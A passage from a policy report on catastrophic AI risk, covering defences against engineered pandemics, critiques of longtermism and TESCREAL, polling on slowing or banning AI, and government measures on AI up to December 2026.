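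Deterrence could stop a government from releasing the virus if the government feared that others would trace the attack and retaliate. It does little against people with no country or data centre to lose. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which killed commuters in Tokyo with nerve gas in 1995, had earlier tried to spread anthrax. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore adds non-proliferation, to keep chips and dangerous models from terrorists. Supporters of deterrence thus still need restrictions to deal with this danger, although deterrence was meant to make restrictions unnecessary.

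Resilience would make the attack harder to carry out. The later essay proposes better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, tracking of dangerous materials, and tests in which trusted experts try to make something dangerous with AI's help. Practical obstacles evidently matter a lot. Aum's anthrax harmed nobody because the sect had used a strain meant for vaccines. But AI might supply some of the missing skill, and a laboratory with its own DNA machine could avoid the screening by not ordering DNA. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the American government has so far done little to build resilience.

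#### After the release

Defensive acceleration is most useful once the virus is spreading. Buterin lists air filtering, ultraviolet light that kills germs in the air, tests that detect an infection within hours, and ways to strengthen the immune system. The figures below use invented reductions to show how such defences would combine, starting from 100 infected people.

| Defences in place | People each case infects | New cases in the sixth round, after 30 days |
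|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | about 4.7 million |
| Clean indoor air, which prevents 60% of infections | 2.4 | about 19,000 |
| Also rapid testing, which prevents half of the rest | 1.2 | about 300 |
| Also stronger immunity, which prevents a quarter of the rest | 0.9 | about 53 |

The three defences together stop the epidemic because each case then infects fewer than one other person on average, but none of them is enough alone. Clean air and sensors also work against unknown viruses.

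The plan fails if most buildings lack the equipment, as they do today. It could also fail if an attacker released several pathogens with different weaknesses, or one that attacked crops. Still, a city can clean its own air without anyone else's agreement, an advantage over both a treaty and a world government.

### Whose values, and what the cure might do

Some critics object to the way the whole discussion is set up. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that the study of existential risk rests on a "Techno-Utopian Approach" with three parts:

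- **Transhumanism** values the exploration of new forms of life beyond the human.
- **Total utilitarianism** seeks the greatest possible total of well-being, whoever has it.
- **Strong longtermism** gives the far future overwhelming weight in at least some important decisions.

Together these beliefs can justify extreme measures, because almost any sacrifice in the present looks small compared with the number of future lives at stake. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of 10¹⁶ future people even if humanity stays on Earth. On that figure, a policy that cut the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 10¹⁰ expected lives, more than the number of people alive today.

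Cremer and Kemp think few people share these values. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% were men, though that figure describes the association and not everyone who studies extinction. Cremer and Kemp also point out that under Bostrom's definition, a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe, which most people would probably find strange.

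They also warn of "response risk", the risk that measures against a catastrophe do more harm than good. One of their examples is the surveillance in Bostrom's paper on the vulnerable world, since an authoritarian state might take it over. Carl Sagan and the astronomer Steven Ostro described a similar problem in 1994. A technology that could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it, and asteroids that threaten humanity are so rare that the defence might be the greater danger.

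Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study the probability of extinction separately from how bad it would be, and they want the public to help decide which risks are worth taking. They don't oppose restricting technology, and they criticise Toby Ord for recommending research on safe AI rather than delaying AI, halting it or putting it under democratic control. They deny that a small group can decide for everyone which sacrifices are worth making, an objection that applies most strongly to world government and mass surveillance.

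#### Replies to Cremer and Kemp

The argument for preventing extinction doesn't depend on longtermism. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023) that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts mainly the people alive now, justifies spending far more on preventing catastrophes than governments do. Ord also appeals to duties towards past generations and to humanity's virtues. Cremer and Kemp accept that such reasons support concern about extinction, but not that they support strong longtermism.

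Their criticism is therefore much stronger against existential risk than against the narrower concept of extinction risk, since they agree that most people would want to avoid extinction. They are also a little unfair to Bostrom, who deliberately left open whether the surveillance he described would be desirable overall. Their appeal to democracy applies to inaction too, because the public never voted to let companies build superintelligence.

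#### Émile Torres

The philosopher Émile Torres once supported longtermism and is now among its harshest critics. In *Against longtermism*, a 2021 essay in Aeon, Torres argues that if a vast future outweighs everything else, present suffering matters little and atrocities can seem justified. Bostrom's 2002 paper does say that a state or coalition might have to act pre-emptively against another country, without its consent, to prevent an existential catastrophe. The draft treaty on superintelligence would also allow such action.

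Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru extended the criticism in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). TESCREAL is an acronym for seven movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace the ambition to build artificial general intelligence to these movements, and the movements' ideas to 20th-century eugenics. On this account, some of the people who now warn about AI helped to start the race to build it.

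Torres wants AI companies to change course. The paper argues that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, and urges researchers to build AI for defined tasks instead. In practice this would stop the attempt to build superintelligence, so Torres agrees with many campaigners for a ban, though for different reasons. Torres rejects the ethics behind much of the debate, and with it the idea that a glorious future could justify the drawbacks of a world authority.

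Defenders of longtermism reply that it doesn't justify atrocities. The philosopher William MacAskill writes in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that people should respect rights even when a calculation seems to favour violating them. This differs from the crude version that Torres attacks, but it leaves open what a government would do if it accepted the calculation without the limits.

The acronym also groups people who want opposite things, since some effective altruists campaign to stop AI while others help to build it. The link with eugenics may explain where some of the ideas came from, but it isn't evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Geoffrey Hinton's warning, for example, is about whether people can control machines more intelligent than themselves, and someone who cares only about people alive today has just as much reason to want to know.

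## Which responses publics, experts and governments support

Most Americans want AI development to slow down, though far fewer want it to stop. Many also want the United States to stay ahead of China. AI researchers have been more divided than the public about slowing down. By December 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government had limited how powerful companies may make their AI systems, and most international agreements on AI committed governments only to discuss or study the subject.

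### Slowing, pausing or banning AI

Pollsters seldom ask about slowing, pausing and banning together, so readers can easily mistake support for one as support for another.

In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll asked people which of four options came closest to their view of what American AI companies should do. An Egyptian report on the poll, El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, gives the figures for the last two options.

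| Option | Share |
|---|---|
| Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | 30% |
| Slow development down, for the same purpose | 47% |
| Keep the current pace | 14% |
| Speed up | 5% |

The 30% chose a moratorium, under which companies could resume once somebody was able to evaluate the systems. Quinnipiac didn't offer a permanent ban. Most of the 77% who want AI stopped or slowed want development to continue, but more slowly. A week earlier, CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow AI down without stopping it, and to develop it faster than China.

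In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 55% of 1,277 adults said slowing AI down would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The 55% is lower than Quinnipiac's 77% mainly because 32% gave Reuters/Ipsos no opinion, compared with about 4% in Quinnipiac's poll. Among people who gave an opinion, the figures are almost identical, at 81% (55 ÷ 68) for Reuters/Ipsos and 80% (77 ÷ 96) for Quinnipiac. About a third of Americans may have no firm view on a slowdown, and they will pick an option if an interviewer reads them a list.

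Other polls ask whether AI is developing too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports results from February, and YouGov (2026) reports results from July. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) covers a September survey by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute NORC. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* gives the detailed September figures.

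| Survey | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov, July 2026 | 63% | 24% | 2% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The share who say "too fast" hardly changed between February and September, despite the Hugging Face incident and the warnings that followed it. The pollsters treated undecided people differently, so there could have been a small rise, but a large one is unlikely. In September, *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported a lower share, half of voters, from another poll. Saying "too fast" also doesn't commit someone to a particular policy, and they may want only better safety tests.

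#### Support for a pause

Support for a six-month pause was already high in April 2023, soon after the open letter that proposed it. YouGov tested three wordings of its question, because the original told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. Between 58% and 61% supported the pause, whichever wording they saw. Rethink Priorities asked a similar question that month and estimated that 51% of Americans supported a pause and 25% opposed it. The majority for a pause was narrower than the majority for slowing down.

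#### Support for a ban

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, paid for the best-known poll on the subject. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) covers 2,000 American adults, interviewed between 29 September and 5 October. Nearly three-quarters wanted advanced AI to develop slowly and under heavy regulation. The institute announced that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. This total combines supporters of a moratorium with supporters of a permanent ban, so it doesn't show that most Americans want a permanent ban. The combined position does match the conditional prohibition in the institute's own *Statement on Superintelligence*.

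A year later, Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. A voter could oppose this and still accept a government project under international supervision.

Support for a ban can fall sharply when people are offered another form of protection. The AI Policy Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for caution, found in its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) that 57% of voters supported banning local data centres, but only 38% did when the question offered standards as an alternative. Just 6% wanted to allow data centres with no AI rules. About a third of the ban's supporters therefore wanted some action on AI and chose a ban because the question offered no other. Support for a ban on superintelligence may fall in the same way, though people who oppose data centres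 often worry about electricity bills, which standards might address more easily than extinction.

#### Support for regulation

Mandatory oversight is more popular than any kind of halt. The AI Policy Institute found that 65% of voters preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models, while 22% preferred voluntary review. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

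People disagree about who should regulate AI. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that 28% of voters preferred the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about one in ten wanted no regulation. By September 2026, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI, according to the Los Angeles Times. A promise to regulate AI therefore has majority support, but a politician could lose much of that support by naming the regulator.

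### Why the majorities vary in size

In 2023, AI Impacts collected the questions that different pollsters had asked Americans about slowing AI. Support ran from 33% to 82%.

| Pollster | Choice offered | For slowing | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | Slow down, keep about the same pace, or accelerate | 33% | 39% same pace, 11% accelerate |
| Data for Progress | A message for slowing, or a message against it | 56% | 35% |
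| AI Policy Institute and YouGov | "Go slowly and deliberately", or speed up, after brief arguments | 82% | 8% |

More people chose Public First's middle option than chose slowing. The wording that got 82% barely describes a slowdown, since a company could claim to be going slowly and deliberately without changing its plans. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports 72% for slowing and 8% for speeding up, also from a poll by the AI Policy Institute and YouGov.

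Quinnipiac's 2026 question, like Public First's, let people choose the current pace, but only 14% did, compared with 39% in Public First's poll. Some of that drop must come from other differences between the polls, such as Quinnipiac's two cautious options, though it is large enough to suggest that the public has become less satisfied with the pace of AI since 2023.

### When the question mentions delay or China

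Several pollsters have told people that caution has drawbacks. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports a Harris poll that mentioned delayed breakthroughs. Other questions mentioned slower development, or contrasted caution with staying ahead of other countries.

| Source | Price of caution in the question | Chose caution | Chose speed, or opposed the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026 | Slower AI development | 86% | 9% |
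| Gallup, 2025 | Slower AI development | 80% | 9% |
| Axios, 2025 | Delayed breakthroughs | 77% | 23% |
| Fox News, 2025 | Less chance of staying ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
| The Straits Times, 2026 | Less chance of staying ahead of the rest of the world | 73% | 23% |

Most people still seem to favour caution when a poll question mentions a delay or a rival. In Quinnipiac's poll, 91% considered guardrails for AI important, and almost as many supported independent standards "even if it slows down AI development". Gallup found majorities in both parties, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans, for keeping rules on safety and data security even if that meant slower progress.

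However, these questions are vague about the drawbacks of caution. Respondents did not have to imagine a cancer drug arriving five years late, or their pension falling because technology shares had crashed. The cautious answers also sound more sensible than the alternatives, since few people will say they oppose developing AI "safely and responsibly". None of the questions covered whether the United States should slow down if China refused to.

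Public support for a freeze can depend heavily on whether it would leave a rival ahead. In May 1982, a *New York Times* and CBS News poll found that about seven in ten Americans favoured a freeze on American and Soviet nuclear weapons, but most of those supporters opposed it if the Soviet Union would end up stronger.

#### Wanting a slowdown and a lead

Many people want to slow AI down and also compete with China. In Quinnipiac's poll, 77% wanted companies to stop or slow down, and El Balad reports that 69% considered it important to compete with China. These figures add up to 146%, so at least 46% of respondents must have given both answers. Similarly, 81% put safety ahead of leading in innovation, so at least half must have held that view and also considered competing with China important. The figures don't show whether any of the 30% who wanted companies to stop also considered competition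 important, because all of them could be among the 31% who didn't.

These wishes are compatible if both countries slow down together, because the American lead would stay about the same. They are also compatible if the United States is far enough ahead to give up some of its lead to work on safety, as Leopold Aschenbrenner hoped. They conflict if China does not slow down and the American lead is small. The pollsters didn't ask respondents which of these situations they thought they were in, and many have probably never considered it.

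An older AI Policy Institute poll, of 1,040 Americans in June 2024, offered a different choice. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports that half of voters wanted the United States to use its lead to prevent *any* country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing, while 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over China. The first option is closer to one superpower policing the world than to a treaty between equals, and probably few respondents thought about how the United States would enforce restrictions on China.

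People also rate competition as less important than control when they judge each goal separately. Slightly fewer than half of adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to compete with China, while eight in ten said the same about human control of AI. A government that negotiated a mutual slowdown would therefore have public support. The same polls offer much weaker evidence that the public would support a government that halted AI on its own.

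### Opinion outside the United States

Britons have given similar answers. In January 2025 YouGov surveyed more than 2,000 British adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. Of these, 60% supported a law against developing AI more intelligent than humans, and 87% supported making developers prove that their systems are safe before release. As in the United States, requiring proof of safety was much more popular than a ban. In principle the two policies could have the same effect, because nobody can yet prove that a superintelligent system would be safe.

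The widest survey, by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, covered over 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025, and found that 70% thought AI needed regulation. Regulation can mean anything from labels on generated images to a ban, so this is weak evidence of support for slowing AI down. Pollsters have asked mostly Americans and Britons about slowing, pausing and banning AI as separate options. There is no comparable evidence from China, which matters as much as the United States for any agreement. People there may also be reluctant to criticise government policy to a pollster.

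### What AI researchers want

In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate than the present one, 27% the present rate and 38% a faster one. In an AI Policy Institute poll the same year, 72% of American voters wanted AI slowed down and 8% wanted it sped up.

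The researchers' answers are surprising given their high estimates of the danger. Some presumably also expected great benefits, or doubted that going slower would make AI safer. Their jobs may have influenced them too. They agreed much more about safety research, which 70% thought should be a higher priority for society.

Researchers may have moved closer to the public since 2023. In the survey that Sandle reported in 2026, over half wanted to slow or stop frontier AI. But recent polls of researchers, such as Cybernews' in October, are too small, or their sampling methods differ too much, to establish a trend.

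Experts and the public hardly differ on regulation. In 2024 Pew asked about 1,000 American AI experts and more than 5,000 other adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Among the experts, 56% chose "not far enough", as did 58% of the public.

Specialists in AI safety and governance agree even more strongly about testing. In 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, asked them which practices the leading laboratories should adopt. Of the 51 who replied, 98% agreed that laboratories should assess risks before release, test models for dangerous capabilities and allow outside audits. The centre chose whom to invite and 41 people didn't reply, so the 98% applies only to a small group of experts. Like the public, though, they agreed more on tests than on what should happen if a model fails them.

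### Opinion on world government

World government was once a popular idea in the United States. In 1946 and 1947, George Gallup's interviewers asked Americans whether the United Nations should become a world government with power to control the armed forces of every country, including their own. A little over half said yes, and between a quarter and a third said no. This result is more impressive than those of most polls on the subject because the question included the largest sacrifice that a world government would demand. American support for the movement collapsed within a few years.

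More recent surveys have asked about an authority with a narrower task. In 2017 the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation that promotes new forms of global governance, commissioned a survey of about 8,000 people in eight countries, including the United States, China and India. About 70% supported a new global organisation with the power to enforce its decisions on global risks. Nearly 60% said they would accept their own country giving up some sovereignty for this. The foundation repeated the survey in ten countries in 2018 and found broadly similar results.

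Everyone read about the same kind of organisation, so those figures can't show whether people supported it because its powers were limited to global risks. For *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (2024), the political scientists Farsan Ghassim and Markus Pauli surveyed people in 17 countries and randomly assigned them to read different descriptions of a world government. Some descriptions said that it would be democratic, and some said that it would deal only with global issues. Because of the random assignment, a difference in support between the groups must come from the description.

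In most of the countries studied, a majority accepted a world government that was democratic and confined to global issues. Both features raised support, and a world government with no further description was less popular. The United States was the main exception, with more opposition than elsewhere.

Support therefore depends partly on limiting the body to global problems and partly on making it democratic. This favours a global agency for one technology, or the limited federation that most American world federalists wanted, over Hu Jiaqi's much broader Great Unification. It is also consistent with people's fear of tyranny, because they are more willing to accept a ruler whose powers are limited and whom they can vote out.

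This evidence is limited because supporting a hypothetical institution commits nobody to anything. "Global issues" also covers much more than extinction, and someone who wants a world authority on climate change might not want one that inspects laboratories. Americans were among the least willing to accept a world government, and an authority over AI would be nearly useless without the United States. Respondents also didn't have to accept the hardest part, the use of force against their own country if it breaks the rules.

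### What governments had agreed by December 2026

Most of what governments have done about advanced AI neither restricts its development nor creates a shared authority, whose decisions would bind several states.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Type |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies that offer AI in the EU | Shared authority within Europe, with bans on some uses |
| California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026 | Large AI developers | Neither |
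| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large AI developers | Neither |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Nobody, since it is voluntary | Neither |
| US–China dialogue on AI, announced in September 2026 | Nobody | Neither |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, created in 2025 | Nobody | Neither |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Nobody yet; it would bind AI companies | Restriction, if Congress passes it |

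#### The White House accord and state laws

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on voluntary safety measures. According to El Balad, these include model evaluations by independent bodies and regular meetings about good practice, but no new binding federal rules. *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*, a South Korean report by 최, contrasts the agreement with the large majority for independent standards in a Quinnipiac poll published the next day. The contrast is fair, but Quinnipiac interviewed its 1,202 respondents on 24–27 September, so they weren't judging the agreement.

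The binding American rules come from the states. California requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, and New York has a similar law. Neither state limits how powerful a model may be or how fast a company may build one. A company that published an honest account of a very dangerous project could comply with much of the California law. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal officials to challenge state AI laws in court, but the AI Policy Institute found that only 16% of voters would bar states from regulating AI.

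#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act goes further and forbids a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, in which an authority rates people by their behaviour and treats them worse as a result. Since August 2025 it has also required developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include loss of control. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue and order it to restrict or withdraw a model.

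The Commission is a shared authority whose decisions apply in all 27 EU member states. It can keep a dangerous model off the European market, but it can't stop an American or Chinese company from training one at home. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the act's duties for "high-risk" uses, such as AI that helps select job applicants, until December 2027 or later, though most of those uses have little to do with extinction.

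#### The United States, China and the United Nations

After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on superintelligence, with the next exchange due by November. The channel could stop one side from mistaking an AI accident for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline only in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, so it would be useful to have a channel for AI before a crisis. But the announcement did not limit what either country may build or provide for inspections, so it is at most a precondition for a restriction.

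In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members summarise the evidence in annual reports but don't recommend policies. The General Assembly approved the members in February 2026 over American opposition. The dialogue is a forum for governments and others, with its first meeting planned for Geneva in July 2026. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, which excludes some of the uses that states are least willing to give up.

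The panel has limited powers, but it could still help governments cooperate. Disagreement about the size of the danger can be enough to prevent cooperation, and a scientific assessment that both the United States and China trusted would reduce that disagreement. American opposition to the panel makes such trust harder to achieve.

#### Proposals after the elections

The strictest measure before Congress is the pair of bills that Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, describes their main provisions:

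- a pause on AI systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, until a federal safety review is working
- a new federal department for AI
- a permanent ban on superintelligence
- up to 20 years in prison for violations

The American bill uses the same threshold as the EU, but a developer that crossed it would have to stop, whereas in Europe it must assess and reduce the risks. The threshold is ten times higher than the one in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty.

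The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for all these measures. Landes notes that both bills remain in committee. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* reports that a proposal by Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to pause data centre construction until Congress passes safeguards is also still in committee. Trump opposes slowing AI down and can veto any of these bills. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, so many Republicans would have to vote for a pause, but only about half of Republican voters think AI is developing too fast.

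In November, local voters approved about 33 of roughly 45 ballot measures against data centres. Landes says the main reasons were electricity bills, noise and pressure on infrastructure. These measures could slow AI even though they were not votes on its dangers. Any slowdown would probably not come soon. Praveen Agrawal, head of the British bank OakNorth's Indian operations, told NDTV that data centres already under construction should keep new models coming through 2028. He said the restrictions mainly threaten projects planned for later. Many estimates put the greatest danger from AI before those projects would have opened.
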